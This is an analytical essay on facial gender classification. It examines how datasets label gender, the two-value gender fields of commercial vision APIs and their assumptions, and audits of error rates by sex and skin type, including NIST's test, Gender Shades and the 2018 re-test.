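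Other researchers hire several annotators for each face through online platforms. For PubFig, a dataset of public figures, three people labelled each image, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. This removes careless answers, but it also removes faces that people find hard to classify, so classifiers are not trained on them.

### Labels from names, profiles and other software

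Buolamwini and Gebru labeled the parliamentarians in PPB using each person's name, title (such as Mr or Ms), and appearance. A title can correct a labeler who mistakes a short-haired woman for a man. But it reflects how an institution addresses someone, which may not match their gender identity, and the gender associated with a first name can vary by country. Andrea, for example, is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in Germany.

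A program copied the gender labels in IMDB-WIKI from people's profiles. Rothe, Timofte and Van Gool explain in *IMDB-WIKI* that they began with IMDb's 100,000 most popular actors and downloaded each person's name, date of birth, gender and pictures. All of a person's pictures have the same gender label, even if they were taken decades apart or before and after the person transitioned.

A more common problem is that the face may belong to someone else. Rothe and colleagues assumed that a picture with only one clearly detected face was likely to show the owner of the profile. But many pictures on IMDb are film stills, and some show a co-star. If a picture on an actress's profile shows only her male co-star, the dataset labels him female. The project page *Learning CNNs from Weakly annotated facial images* reports that the IMDb part of the dataset contains 860,000 faces in about 460,000 images,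 so there are many chances to label the wrong face.

Alvi, Zisserman and Nellåker (2018), in *Turning a Blind Eye*, used a commercial product, Microsoft's Azure Face API, to find the errors. It estimated gender and age for 150,000 of the IMDb images. They discarded an image if Microsoft's gender label differed from IMDb's or if the two ages were more than ten years apart, which left 60,000 images. A gender classifier trained and tested on the original images was 75% accurate, while one trained and tested on the cleaned images was 99% accurate.

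That improvement overstates what cleaner training data achieved, because the cleaning also changed the test. The researchers had removed every test image that Microsoft's software labelled differently from IMDb. IMDb was wrong about some of those images, but the software may have been wrong about others. A woman correctly labelled in IMDb would be removed if the software labelled her male. If the software makes such errors more often for one group, this cleaning removes a larger share of that group's images.

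Other researchers have cleaned the dataset by hand, but *FP-Age* (2021) reports that many images still had incorrect labels afterwards.

Software can also assign the labels. Merler and colleagues used a gender model trained on IMDB-WIKI to score their million Flickr faces, and separately had three people label each face. On a scale from 0 to 1, the human labels averaged 0.49, an almost even split between the genders, while the model's scores averaged 0.27, a heavy skew towards one gender. A new classifier trained on those scores would learn the same error.

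### How researchers document their labels

Scheuerman and colleagues studied how researchers define race and gender by searching two large libraries of computing research for papers on facial analysis from 2014 to 2019. They read 277 papers, listed the datasets the papers mentioned, and examined the documentation of 92 image datasets. Of these, 34 gave no information about race or gender, and 25 gave only totals, such as the percentage of women. In the other 33, each image had a gender label, and in 15 of those, each image also had a race label.

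Only 4 of the 33 datasets explained how their gender labels were assigned, and only 2 of those, PPB and *Diversity in Faces*, cited a source for their categories. Both took the categories from earlier systems. PPB used "male" and "female" on the grounds that existing benchmarks and commercial classifiers did, and *Diversity in Faces* referred to the work behind IMDB-WIKI, where gender is a field copied from a website.

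Almost all of the 92 datasets had two gender categories. One exception, a dataset of facial expressions, listed 5% of its faces as "unsure". PubFig had labels for "male" and "attractive woman", but none for women in general. Only one dataset mentioned transgender people, and its makers treated hormone therapy as a difficulty for face recognition.

The study measures documentation, so a careful team that wrote nothing down counts the same as a careless one. Scheuerman and colleagues selected papers by keywords such as "face recognition", so they may have missed datasets used only for gender classification. But a developer who downloads one of these datasets has the same documentation the researchers had, and usually can't tell whether a label came from the person in the photograph, a stranger or a program.

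### An experiment with different training photographs

Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, built a gender classifier to study pictures in online searches and news posts. *The challenges of using machine learning to identify gender in images*, published in 2019, describes Pew's experiment on how the choice of training photographs affected the results. The experiment used seven collections: LFW, Brazilian politicians, a sample of US adults, Black celebrities, Asian celebrities, older celebrities, and search results for phrases such as "French man" covering 100 countries.

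Pew Research Center trained 2,400 models on images from seven collections, according to its *Methodology*. All the models were based on the VGG-16 network, and each learned from 1,204 images, half of men and half of women. For each collection, 300 models learned from its images alone. The remaining 300 learned from a mixture, with 172 images from each collection. All the models were then tested on the same set of 2,478 other images, drawn equally from the seven collections.

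The models trained on the mixture of collections labelled 87% of the test images correctly, compared with 74% to 82% for those trained on a single collection. Every model was trained on the same number of images and the same ratio of men to women, so Pew Research Center concluded that more diverse training data had improved accuracy.

However, the design favoured the models trained on the mixture. They had been trained on all seven kinds of picture in the test, while each of the others had been trained on only one. Pew acknowledges that the collections also differed in resolution, pose and other respects besides who was in them. The set of Black celebrities contained only 22 people and the set of older celebrities only 21, so a model trained on either learned from very few different faces.

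The sampling method probably added to the advantage, because the researchers could draw the same image more than once. The training pools averaged 1,204 images per collection. At that size, a model trained on one collection would have been trained on about 760 different images, and a model trained on the mixture on about 1,120. The experiment is good evidence that training photographs should resemble the pictures a classifier will be used on, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from demographic diversity.

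The models were trained on equal numbers of men and women, but they weren't equally accurate for both. Six of the eight training sets produced models that were better at labelling men, and the other two produced models that were substantially better at labelling women. In Pew's example, a model with an overall accuracy of 76% labels 93% of men correctly but only 60% of women. Because the training sets were balanced, a shortage of women in the photographs cannot explain that gap.

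### Too few faces, unusual faces and wrong labels

People often use the term "biased data" for several problems that have different causes and remedies. A dataset may contain too few people from a group, contain plenty of them but show them in an untypical way, or give them labels that are wrong or open to dispute.

A shortage of photographs of some groups is the easiest fault to measure, with figures such as Adience's 86.2%, and adding more photographs of those groups can fix it. This works less well if the new photographs are themselves unusual, as photographs of celebrities tend to be.

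Women are the majority in CelebA, but lipstick is still a strong cue for "female" in the dataset. Among the 10,136 images that Wu and colleagues compared in pairs, the original labels marked 5,648 as not male and 4,882 as wearing lipstick. If nearly everyone with lipstick was a woman, about 86% of the women's pictures showed it.

Muthukumar and colleagues trained a classifier on CelebA and tested it on a close copy of PPB. It correctly labelled 97.5% of the lighter-skinned men but only 86.8% of the lighter-skinned women, although CelebA includes many lighter-skinned women. Parliamentarians differ from celebrities in age, make-up and dress, which may explain the gap in accuracy, but the test didn't separate these factors.

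Age can mislead a classifier in the same way. In the IMDb pictures, women tend to be younger than men. Alvi and colleagues trained a network on these pictures to estimate age, then tested it on equal numbers of men and women of each age. It tended to underestimate women's ages and overestimate men's. More photographs from the same website would have the same age gap between women and men.

The effect of wrong labels depends on whose photographs have them. Suppose that 3% of the women in a training set are labelled "male". If the errors are spread evenly, they mostly make the classifier a little less confident. But if a tenth of the women have short hair and all the errors are among them, 30% of the short-haired women have the wrong label, and training pushes the scores of women like them towards "male". Adding photographs doesn't help if the same annotators label them the same way. Someone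 has to correct the labels, preferably by asking the people in the pictures. Neither of the available labels would be correct for a non-binary person.

### What vendors train on

Vendors rarely disclose their training photographs. When Buolamwini and Gebru examined the gender classifiers of Microsoft, IBM and Face++ in 2017, they found that the companies' descriptions didn't mention the training data. IBM later published *Diversity in Faces* for other researchers to use, but didn't state in the paper which photographs had trained its own product.

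Public datasets therefore provide only indirect evidence about commercial software. In tests by Muthukumar and colleagues, a classifier trained on CelebA labelled 70.5% of darker-skinned women correctly, while IBM's product labelled 82.5% correctly. Both did worse on this group than on any other, but judging IBM's product by the CelebA result would have underestimated its accuracy. IBM may have used more varied photographs, a better network or both. A vendor with millions of private images could have avoided CelebA's faults, or repeated them on a larger scale by collecting celebrity pictures from the same kinds of website.

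## What a two-option gender field assumes

A customer's program receives a reply made up of named fields, not the embedding or the training photographs. The vendor decides in advance which values each field can take, and nearly all vendors have chosen the same two for gender, male and female.

### What the services return

Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, in *How Computers See Gender* (2019), compared ten commercial image-analysis services. They read the documentation and marketing material, and they sent the services stock photographs of people, animals, objects and scenery. Eight of the ten had a gender field, and every one of those fields had two values:

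| Service | Values of the gender field | Score with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Rekognition | Male, Female | Yes |
| Betaface | Male, Female | Yes |
| IBM Watson | Male, Female | Yes |
| Kairos | M, F | Yes |
| Clarifai | Masculine, Feminine | Yes |
| DeepSight | Male, Female | No |
| Face++ | Male, Female | No |
| Microsoft Azure | Male, Female | No |
| Google Cloud Vision | No gender field | – |
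| Imagga | No gender field | – |

Clarifai called its field "gender appearance", which describes only how someone looks, but the field still allowed only two answers. Kairos returned two scores that added up to 1, such as 0.99999 for male and 0.00001 for female. Clarifai also showed both scores, which were 0.500002 for female and 0.49997 for male for a picture of a young woman standing next to a statue. A customer who stored only the label would have the same record for her as for a woman who scored 0.99 for female.

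The vendors differed more over race. Amazon, Google and IBM had no field for race or ethnicity, while Clarifai, Kairos, Betaface and Face++ did. Vendors decide which human characteristics their products classify, and Google sold face analysis without a gender field.

The format has hardly changed since. Amazon Web Services' developer reference, *Amazon Rekognition* (2025), gives "Male" and "Female" as the only valid values for gender. Luxand's *Gender, Age and Expression Recognition* documents the same two, each with its own confidence score. Face++'s *Face Attributes* and Tencent Cloud's *DetectFaceAttributes*, which Tencent updated in May 2026, both list gender alongside "beauty", which also depends on the observer's judgment.

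Amazon's manual also describes a second gender field, used in its celebrity recognition function, with four values: male, female, nonbinary and unlisted. Amazon can supply a person's "known gender identity" only after the software has matched the face to a famous person. The same photograph of a non-binary actor could therefore produce "Nonbinary" from one Amazon function and "Female" from another. The two results don't strictly conflict, because Amazon says that face analysis doesn't determine gender identity.

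### Image labels that contradict the field

Several of these vendors also sell image labelling, which returns a list of words for what the software detects in a picture, such as "person", "beard" or "dress". Many of the words are gendered, and Scheuerman and colleagues found that they often conflicted with the gender field or with each other. For one image, Amazon's gender field scored "female" at 0.992, while its image label "female" scored only 0.612. Clarifai labelled the young woman beside the statue both "boy" (0.91) and "girl" (0.904). Microsoft's gender field correctly returned "male" for a muscular trans man, but its image labels for him included both "man" and "woman". Google, which had no gender field, returned the label "lady" for a trans man with long wavy hair, eyeliner and red lipstick.

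The gender field's two scores add up to 1, while labelling software scores each word separately, as present or absent. Each word has its own z in the sigmoid function, so "man" and "woman" could both score 0.8, or both 0.1. The rule that a face must be one or the other comes from the format of the gender field, not from anything the software finds by examining faces.

The contradictory labels are poor evidence that the software detected anything about a person's gender. They describe the whole picture, so Clarifai's "boy" may have referred to the statue, and some labels are mistakes. The vocabulary was also binary. It had words for men, women, boys and girls, but the researchers saw no label such as "trans man".

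### The four assumptions

A two-option gender field would cause few problems if there were only two categories, everyone belonged to exactly one, nobody changed category, and a person's face showed which one was theirs.

The first assumption is false for gender identity, since some people are non-binary, and it isn't quite true of sex either. Keyes (2018), in *The Misgendering Machines*, points to the wide range of intersex conditions, in which a person's body doesn't meet the usual criteria for either sex. A vendor could add a third value to the field, but the classifier would need some visual sign that a person is non-binary, and non-binary people have no common look. Amazon's celebrity field can have four values because it doesn't depend on appearance.

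A system with only two gender categories could still let people belong to both or neither. On a paper form, people can tick both boxes or leave both blank, even if the designer didn't intend this. A gender classifier doesn't allow either option, because its scores for the two categories must add up to 1. One person in the Instagram pictures that Scheuerman and colleagues collected described themselves as agender (having no gender) and wore a T-shirt with the words "not cis". Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft labelled this person male, and Amazon labelled them female.

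Using a gender label assumes that gender is permanent when someone stores the label or compares it with an older one. Each request concerns only one image, and two pictures of the same person can get different labels. Kairos, on a page explaining its products, suggests using gender to check identity. It says that if the gender in a new photograph differs from the gender in the stored one, "there is obviously not a facial match". That rule would reject a person who had transitioned between the two photographs, or whom the software had mislabelled in one of them. Kairos gives an accuracy of 92% for one of its products. If errors on the two pictures were independent, the labels would differ for about 15% of genuine matches (2 × 0.92 × 0.08). The real figure would probably be lower, because software tends to repeat its mistakes on the same face, but it would still be high for an identity check.

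Kairos also states the fourth assumption openly, saying that in most cases people can tell "at a glance" whether a face is male or female. It explains that all faces start out on a female pattern and that testosterone then gives males heavier brows, larger jaws and thinner lips. These are average differences, and many men and women don't fit them. The explanation also gives reason to doubt that gender in a face is permanent, since some transgender people take testosterone. Kairos itself adds that babies' faces are hard to tell apart, and that people tend to see an androgynous face as male when it looks angry and as female when it looks happy or afraid.

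### The same assumptions in the research literature

Vendors didn't invent these assumptions. Keyes read 58 research papers published from 1995 to 2017 in seven of the most-cited pattern recognition journals and conferences. Of these, 28 were about recognising gender, and the other 30 used gender to test a more general method. Keyes recorded whether each paper explicitly or implicitly treated gender as binary, unchangeable, and determined by physical features.

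| Assumption | Papers about gender (28) | Papers using it as a test case (30) | All papers (58) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender is binary | 92.9% | 96.7% | 94.8% |
| Gender cannot change | 71.4% | 73.3% | 72.4% |
| Physical features determine gender | 82.1% | 40.0% | 60.3% |

The first row is the most reliable, because a reader can easily check whether a paper sorts faces into two groups. The row shows what the researchers built, which may differ from what they believed about gender, since some may have used two labels only because their dataset had two.

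The second row involves more interpretation. Keyes's examples include a paper whose researchers suspected that a person tagged as female was "a man in a wig", and another that grouped gender with age and race as biological traits. Neither paper says that gender can't change, and age, which the second paper groups with gender, does change. Keyes also coded the papers alone, so there is no second reader's judgement to compare. On the other hand, most of the papers outside the 72.4% don't discuss whether gender can change, and Keyes doesn't count that as accepting that it can.

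The figure for test-case papers in the third row is low for a similar reason. Many of these papers said little about gender. Others relied on aspects of appearance other than the body, for example by noting that a person with a moustache is less likely to wear lipstick.

Keyes chose prominent venues to capture the field's norms, and may have missed influential papers in more specialised ones. The results are so uniform that a few missing papers would hardly change the finding that nearly everyone used two categories.

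### Sex, identity or perceived gender

Suppose that a service labels each of these people "female". Whether the label is correct depends on what it is supposed to measure:

| Person in the photograph | Sex assigned at birth | Gender identity | Perceived gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cisgender male actor in a convincing wig | Wrong | Wrong | Correct |
| A trans man whom onlookers take for a man | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
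| A cisgender woman whom onlookers take for a man | Correct | Correct | Wrong |
| A non-binary person, assigned female at birth, whom onlookers take for a woman | Correct | Wrong | Correct |

Vendors and researchers have not agreed on what the gender field records. Kairos's account of testosterone suggests that the company means sex. Amazon's documentation seems to mean perceived gender, but it doesn't specify whether labeling the actor in a wig "female" in its example would be a mistake.

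Early researchers seem to have been trying to identify people's sex. Scheuerman, Pape and Hanna (2021) recount in *Auto-essentialization* that SexNet, a neural network from 1991, mislabelled 8.1% of faces, while people mislabelled 11.6%. That comparison makes little sense if the correct label is whatever onlookers decide.

The 2019 study of commercial services instead compared their output with people's own gender identity, as shown by the gender hashtags they had put on their Instagram pictures. It found more errors for transgender people than for others. A vendor could reply that some of those errors correctly predicted what a stranger would have said. The study can't show whether this is true, because the researchers didn't ask strangers to judge the same pictures.

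### Predicting a casual observer

The best case for the two-option field is that it records perceived gender, since a photograph can't show identity. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defines gender in such systems as a prediction of "a casual observer's report of their perception". The researchers, from Amazon Web Services, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the California Institute of Technology, were testing classifiers on computer-generated faces, which have no actual sex or identity to check a label against. They compare labelling these faces to calling the Venus de Milo female and Michelangelo's David male, although both are marble.

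Defining gender as perceived gender makes the task coherent. The definition matches how annotators label many training photographs, and anyone can check a classifier's output against it by showing the same faces to people. Some users also need to know perceived gender. A researcher studying discrimination by strangers, for instance, may care more about how strangers see a person than about how the person identifies. For other purposes, perceived gender is only an indirect measure of what the user wants to know. Scheuerman and colleagues suggest in their 2019 study that a cosmetics advertiser would do better with a label for make-up, which would include everyone who wears it.

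The definition still leaves open which observer's perception the software should predict. Balakrishnan and colleagues had five online workers rate each face on a five-step scale from male to female. For most of the attributes they studied, including some besides gender, the five answers typically had a spread of about a tenth of the scale, which is less than one step. They consider this good agreement, and it does suggest that perceptions are stable enough to measure.

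Workers can also agree perfectly that a face is ambiguous, if all five choose the middle step. The researchers removed faces with an average rating between 0.4 and 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, before analysing the results. For example, they would remove a face rated 0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75, because its average is 0.45. This was reasonable for an experiment on clearly perceived men and women. A shop camera can't exclude ambiguous faces in this way, and a commercial gender field would report them as male or female.

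Wu and colleagues found that observers also disagree about a small share of the real photographs in CelebA, so those pictures have no single perceived gender. People who meet someone in person have more to go on than a cropped face. Keyes cites sociological research that people judge each other's gender from posture, dress and voice, and afterwards justify the judgement by pointing to physical features. The same person's gender may therefore be perceived differently in another setting or by another observer.

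A vendor that adopts this definition should test its software against the judgements of several onlookers and report who those onlookers were. Datasets such as IMDB-WIKI and PPB are unsuitable for this test because their labels don't come from onlookers alone.

The larger problem is how developers use the result. Amazon explains the gender label in its documentation, but the reply a program receives contains only "Gender", "Female" and a confidence score, with no indication that the label reflects how a person looks to an observer. A developer can copy the value into a customer's profile, where the next reader will probably take it as a fact about the customer. Clarifai's "gender appearance" was a better name for the field, but a program can convert its value "feminine" to "Ms" just as easily.

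Even researchers have made this mistake. Keyes examined 12 papers that used gender recognition as a tool, mostly to study social networks. None explained how the software defined gender or mentioned transgender people. One paper noted that its race categories were limited to Asian, Black and White, but gave "male or female" for gender without comment. Another supported its gender labels by citing the software's average confidence of about 95%, which doesn't measure how often the labels were right. A third compared the labels with how people described themselves. The software labelled as female 82% of the Twitter users whose profiles contained words such as "mother" or "wife", and as male 86% of those whose profiles contained words such as "dad" or "husband". Some of the pictures may have shown other people, but the researchers wanted to know the account holder's gender, and an onlooker's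 impression was only a substitute for it.

Under the casual-observer definition, some misgendering also counts as correct. If strangers regularly take a trans woman for a man, software that perfectly predicts their judgments will label her male. Critics such as Keyes and defenders such as Balakrishnan and colleagues agree that the software has no access to her gender identity. They disagree about whether an estimate of strangers' impressions is worth producing, and whether anyone should sell it under the name "gender".

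### The historical argument

Scheuerman, Pape and Hanna (2021) argue that reading gender from faces also carries assumptions about race. They introduce the term "auto-essentialization" for using automated tools to treat gender and racial differences as fixed and natural, as colonial rulers and scientists did.

The argument begins with European empires imposing a division into men and women on societies that had other arrangements. In India, British officials used the penal code and the Criminal Tribes Act against hijras, a group that didn't fit European ideas of men and women. European scientists also used differences between the sexes to rank races. The physician Havelock Ellis claimed that white women had the broadest hips and that a broad pelvis marked the "highest" races. Others measured faces and skulls for the same purpose. Belgian scientists did this in Rwanda, where in 1933 the colonial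 authorities introduced identity cards stating each holder's ethnicity. On this account, gender classifiers combine the two practices, because they assign a binary gender from the face and treat white faces as the standard.

The history supports the claims that a strict two-way division isn't universal and that scientists have used bodily measurements to justify racial hierarchy. It doesn't establish that those scientists' work led to today's software. Scheuerman and colleagues concede that earlier scientists looked for binary sex mainly in parts of the body other than the face. They also don't show that developers of gender classifiers drew on physiognomy, the supposed practice of judging character from facial features. SexNet's developers referred to research on how the brain responds to faces. The connection is mostly a similarity in ways of thinking, which may be a good reason for suspicion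 but can't explain why a particular classifier makes errors.

A classifier that Brunelli and Poggio published in 1992 used 16 facial measurements. The most important were eyebrow thickness, the distance between eyebrows and eyes, and nose width. The training data consisted mainly of white undergraduates' faces. A rule about nose width that separates men from women in one population may fail in another where the average nose width is different. White faces would then literally be the standard, though an unrepresentative sample is enough to explain this, whatever the developers thought about race.

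The classifier, which used 16 simple measurements, was right about 92% of the faces used to build it and 87.5% of new ones. Scheuerman and colleagues conclude that facial features don't map onto a male/female binary. The result only weakly supports that conclusion, because so few measurements could easily miss differences that a better classifier would find. Later classifiers, such as NEC's, were more accurate.

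For modern products, the paper relies on *Gender Shades* and a 2018 video by Joy Buolamwini, who co-wrote that study. In the video, Amazon's software labels a portrait of Ida B. Wells, the Black American journalist, male with 92.9% confidence. A single portrait shows that such an error can happen, but not how often. Scheuerman and colleagues acknowledge that vendors improved their accuracy for darker-skinned women after audits, so at least part of the gap was not inherent in a two-option label. They reply that a more accurate product still looks for gender in the structure of the face. That objection would apply just as much to a classifier with equal error rates for every group.

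## Measured error rates by sex and skin type

The main public tests, run from 2012 to 2021 on the software of the time, found unequal error rates across groups in every commercial gender classifier they covered. The testers compared the software's output with "male" or "female" labels from official records or human labellers.

### NIST's test

Ngan and Grother's test for NIST used far more photographs than any published before it. Developers sent in finished programs, and NIST ran them without further training, because customers use such software as it comes. The photographs came from visa applications and from mugshots that police forces had sent to the FBI. There were 472,762 images of females and 479,004 of males. These are the error rates of each developer's most accurate program:

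| Developer | Females | Males |
|---|---|---|
| NEC | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| Cognitec | 11.3% | 2.1% |
| Neurotechnology | 11.3% | 5.0% |
| MITRE | 11.4% | 7.0% |
| Tsinghua University | 12.3% | 10.5% |
| Zhuhai-Yisheng | 18.1% | 5.6% |

All the programs made more errors on females than on males. NEC's lead came entirely from its results on females. The German company Cognitec did slightly better than NEC on males but mislabelled more than twice as many females.

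Age probably explains part of the difference between the sexes. Ngan and Grother broke down the results for 243,023 visa photographs by age, and the error rates of the NEC and Cognitec programs changed a great deal:

| Age | NEC, females | NEC, males | Cognitec, females | Cognitec, males |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 32.0% | 27.9% | 22.9% | 17.4% |
| 21–30 | 2.7% | 1.3% | 2.5% | 2.1% |
| 41–50 | 3.6% | 1.2% | 7.5% | 0.5% |
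| 61–70 | 9.3% | 2.6% | 24.9% | 0.5% |
| 81–90 | 17.5% | 8.0% | 50.3% | 2.1% |

For people in their twenties, Cognitec's program was almost as accurate for women as for men. For women over 80 it was no better than chance, although that group had only 457 photographs. The gap between the sexes would therefore be much smaller in a shop with young customers than in one with old customers. Zhuhai-Yisheng's program labelled most children aged ten or under as female, so it classified 94% of the girls correctly but only 16% of the boys.

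Ngan and Grother also compared visa photographs of people aged 11 to 40 from 14 places: Argentina, Brazil, China, Colombia, India, Israel, Japan, Korea, Mexico City, Peru, the Philippines, Poland, Russia and Taiwan. Most of the programs were least accurate for Japan and Taiwan, where they made more errors on men than on women. Neurotechnology's program mislabelled 37% of Japanese men and fewer than 1% of Japanese women. NEC's best program, by contrast, did well on Taiwan but was least accurate for Argentina.

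NIST's test was large, but it couldn't show how well the software worked on dark-skinned people. None of the 14 places is in Africa or the Caribbean, as Buolamwini and Gebru pointed out in *Gender Shades* (they counted ten places, but the NIST report lists 14). Country is also a poor guide to skin colour, since the figure for Brazil combines people of every skin tone. The mugshots probably included many Black Americans, but NIST published no results by race.

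### Building the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark

To measure error rates by sex and skin type, Buolamwini and Gebru needed photographs of many darker- and lighter-skinned men and women. They looked for countries with mostly darker-skinned or mostly lighter-skinned populations and a high share of women in parliament. Rwanda had the highest share in the world. Senegal and South Africa came next among African countries, and Iceland, Finland and Sweden supplied most of the lighter-skinned members. The parliaments' websites had named official portraits under licences that allowed reuse.

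Official portraits are easy to classify because the sitters cooperate, face the camera and either smile or keep a neutral expression. The researchers chose them deliberately and expected higher error rates on everyday photographs.

Three people, including both researchers, labelled each portrait by gender and skin type, and a dermatologist decided the final skin type. The researchers then merged the six Fitzpatrick types into "lighter" and "darker", partly because judging skin type from a photograph can easily be off by one type. The scale is also coarse at the dark end, since three of its six types can apply to people others see as White. The 1,270 parliamentarians included about 271 darker women, 318 darker men, 296 lighter women and 385 lighter men. "Women" and "men" here mean people the labellers perceived as women or men, with the help of names and titles.

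The benchmark is well balanced by sex and skin type, but not by much else. It includes no parliament from Asia or the Americas. Politicians also tend to be older and more formally dressed than the general public, and the researchers didn't record anyone's age.

### Results for Microsoft, Face++ and IBM

In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru tested three services. They chose Microsoft and IBM for their size, and Face++ because earlier research had found that face recognition from Asia and from the West each did better on its own region's faces. The error rates were:

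| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

The last row shows that IBM's service was 87.9% accurate overall, but not how its errors were distributed. It mislabelled about 154 of the 1,270 people. That included about 94 of the 271 darker women, but only about 60 of the other 999 people, including one of the 385 lighter men. Darker women were 21% of the benchmark but accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors, depending on the service.

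The overall figure would also have looked better on an older benchmark. IJB-A, the NIST benchmark, consists of 4.4% darker women, 16.0% darker men, 20.2% lighter women and 59.4% lighter men. If IBM's four error rates had stayed the same, its overall error rate on that mix of people would have been

0.044 × 34.7 + 0.160 × 12.0 + 0.202 × 7.1 + 0.594 × 0.3 ≈ 5.1%

The same software would thus have been about 95% accurate, and nobody would have had much reason to look further.

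The gaps are too large to be explained by chance. With 271 darker-skinned women in the sample, the margin of error for that group is about five or six percentage points either way, so IBM's true error rate for similar portraits was probably between 29% and 40%, and Microsoft's between 16% and 26%. The difference between IBM and Face++ for this group is within that margin of error.

Face++ had its lowest error rate for darker men and its highest for darker women, so darker skin alone didn't make its labels wrong. Almost all of its mistakes were women labeled as male. A lower threshold for "female" might have corrected some of them, but Face++ returned no score, so neither the auditors nor its customers could try one.

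The error rates were higher still for women with the darkest skin, type VI on the scale. Two of the services mislabelled 46.5% and 46.8% of them, according to MIT News, which likens the results to guessing. Buolamwini (2019) makes the same comparison in *Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)*, her written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives. (The testimony misprints the error rate for lighter men as at most .08% instead of 0.8%.) The comparison fits the error rates for these women, but the software was strongly biased towards labelling darker faces "male". Random guessing would also mislabel about half of the men, whereas none of the three services mislabelled more than 12% of the darker men.

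### Recall and precision in the published table

*Gender Shades* calls its main measure "positive predictive value" (PPV, or precision) and defines the error rate as one minus PPV. It also has a column labeled "true positive rate" (TPR, or recall). The numbers show that these two labels are swapped.

Take Microsoft. The benchmark has about 566 women and 704 men, and the table gives error rates of 10.7% for women and 2.6% for men. Suppose that these are shares of the people in each group, as in recall. Microsoft then labelled about 61 women "male" and 18 men "female":

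| | Label "female" | Label "male" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 505 | 61 | 566 |
| Men | 18 | 686 | 704 |
| Total | 523 | 747 | 1,270 |

Of the 523 faces labeled "female", 505 are women, a precision of 96.6%. Precision for "male" is 686 out of 747, or 91.8%. The table in *Gender Shades* lists these precision figures as 96.5% and 91.7% in the column for TPR, which means recall. Its column for PPV, which means precision, lists 89.3% for women, which is their recall (505 out of 566). The 79 total errors match the overall error rate of 6.3% to within rounding.

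Buolamwini and Gebru's text fits this reading. They explain the high TPR for women by saying that a face labelled female is more likely to have the right label than a face labelled male, which describes precision. They also say they followed NIST in using PPV, and NIST's formula divides the number of correctly labelled women by the total number of women.

The mix-up doesn't change the findings. The 34.7% is the share of darker-skinned women whom IBM's system mislabelled, as most readers assumed, and is directly comparable with NIST's figures. But a reader who took the column names literally would conclude that about a third of the darker-skinned faces IBM labelled "female" belonged to men, when the real share was about 18%.

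### The South African portraits

Of the 589 darker-skinned parliamentarians, 570 came from the three African countries, and 590 of the 681 lighter-skinned ones came from the Nordic countries. Comparing error rates by skin type therefore also meant comparing photographs from different parliaments. The European portraits tended to have higher resolution, and those from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting, so worse photographs might have caused the extra errors on darker-skinned faces.

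South Africa offered a check, because its parliament had members of both groups and a consistent style of portrait. The 437 South Africans included about 154 darker women, 192 darker men, 27 lighter women and 64 lighter men. The error rates were:

| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker women | 23.8% | 36.0% | 33.1% |
| Darker men | 0.0% | 0.5% | 5.7% |
| Lighter women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
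| Lighter men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% |

The pattern held among the South African parliamentarians alone, where Microsoft's classifier mislabelled about 37 darker-skinned women and nobody else. If its true error rate had been the same for all the South African women, the chance of finding no errors among the 27 lighter-skinned women would have been well under 1%. Differences between parliaments' photographs therefore can't explain the whole gap.

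The zero error rates for lighter women come from a sample of only 27, so the true rates could be well above zero. A classifier with a true error rate near 11% would still make no errors on a sample that size about one time in twenty. IBM mislabelled 7.1% of lighter women in the full benchmark, and at that rate it would get all 27 right about one time in seven. The South African portraits are enough to show that there was a gap, but not to measure it precisely.

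Checking portraits from a single parliament rules out differences between parliaments, but it doesn't establish Buolamwini and Gebru's conclusion that image quality didn't distort their findings. As they note, default camera settings often expose lighter skin better than darker skin, so one camera in one room can still take a worse picture of a darker-skinned person.

### The 2018 re-test

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, by which time all three companies had released new versions. They added Amazon and Kairos and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The error rates for darker women were:

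| Service | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |

The "17.7% - 30.4% reduction in error" reported in the paper's summary is in percentage points. IBM's error rate fell by 17.7 points, but the new version still made about half as many errors as the old one. Microsoft's fell by 19.3 points, which removed more than nine-tenths of its errors.

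Microsoft's new software labelled nearly all of the darker women correctly from the same portraits used in 2017. Despite any flaws in image quality, the photographs therefore contained enough information for a classifier to agree with the human labellers.

Amazon's Rekognition did about as badly in 2018 as the worst services had in 2017. It mislabelled none of the lighter men but 19% of all the women, according to VentureBeat, a technology news site. Overall, it mislabelled about 110 people (8.7%), of whom about 85 were darker women. Even at the three companies that had improved, darker women remained the group with the most errors.

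The re-test left out any face that a service failed to detect. If a detector misses darker faces more often than lighter ones, the table understates how much worse the whole service works on darker faces.

### Amazon's reply and its own test

AWS called the re-test misleading in a blog post by Matt Wood, its general manager for artificial intelligence. He objected in part that Amazon had updated Rekognition in November 2018, after the test and before its publication. The update is a fair reason not to apply the 31% to the newer software, but it doesn't make the result wrong for the version customers were using in August.

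Wood also reported a test of the new version on more than 12,000 images, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups: South Asian, Hispanic, East Asian, Caucasian, African American and Middle Eastern. Amazon found "no significant difference" in accuracy between the groups. A test of this size could easily detect a gap like the one in the re-test. If the software had mislabelled 31% of the African American women and none of the African American men, its error rate for African Americans overall would have been over 15%.

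But Amazon published no error rates, didn't release the images, and didn't group people by skin type. In an open letter, 26 researchers objected to this, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at AWS. They argued that ethnicity is a social category and can't replace skin type, according to Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*. An average for African Americans could hide a higher error rate for the darkest-skinned women.

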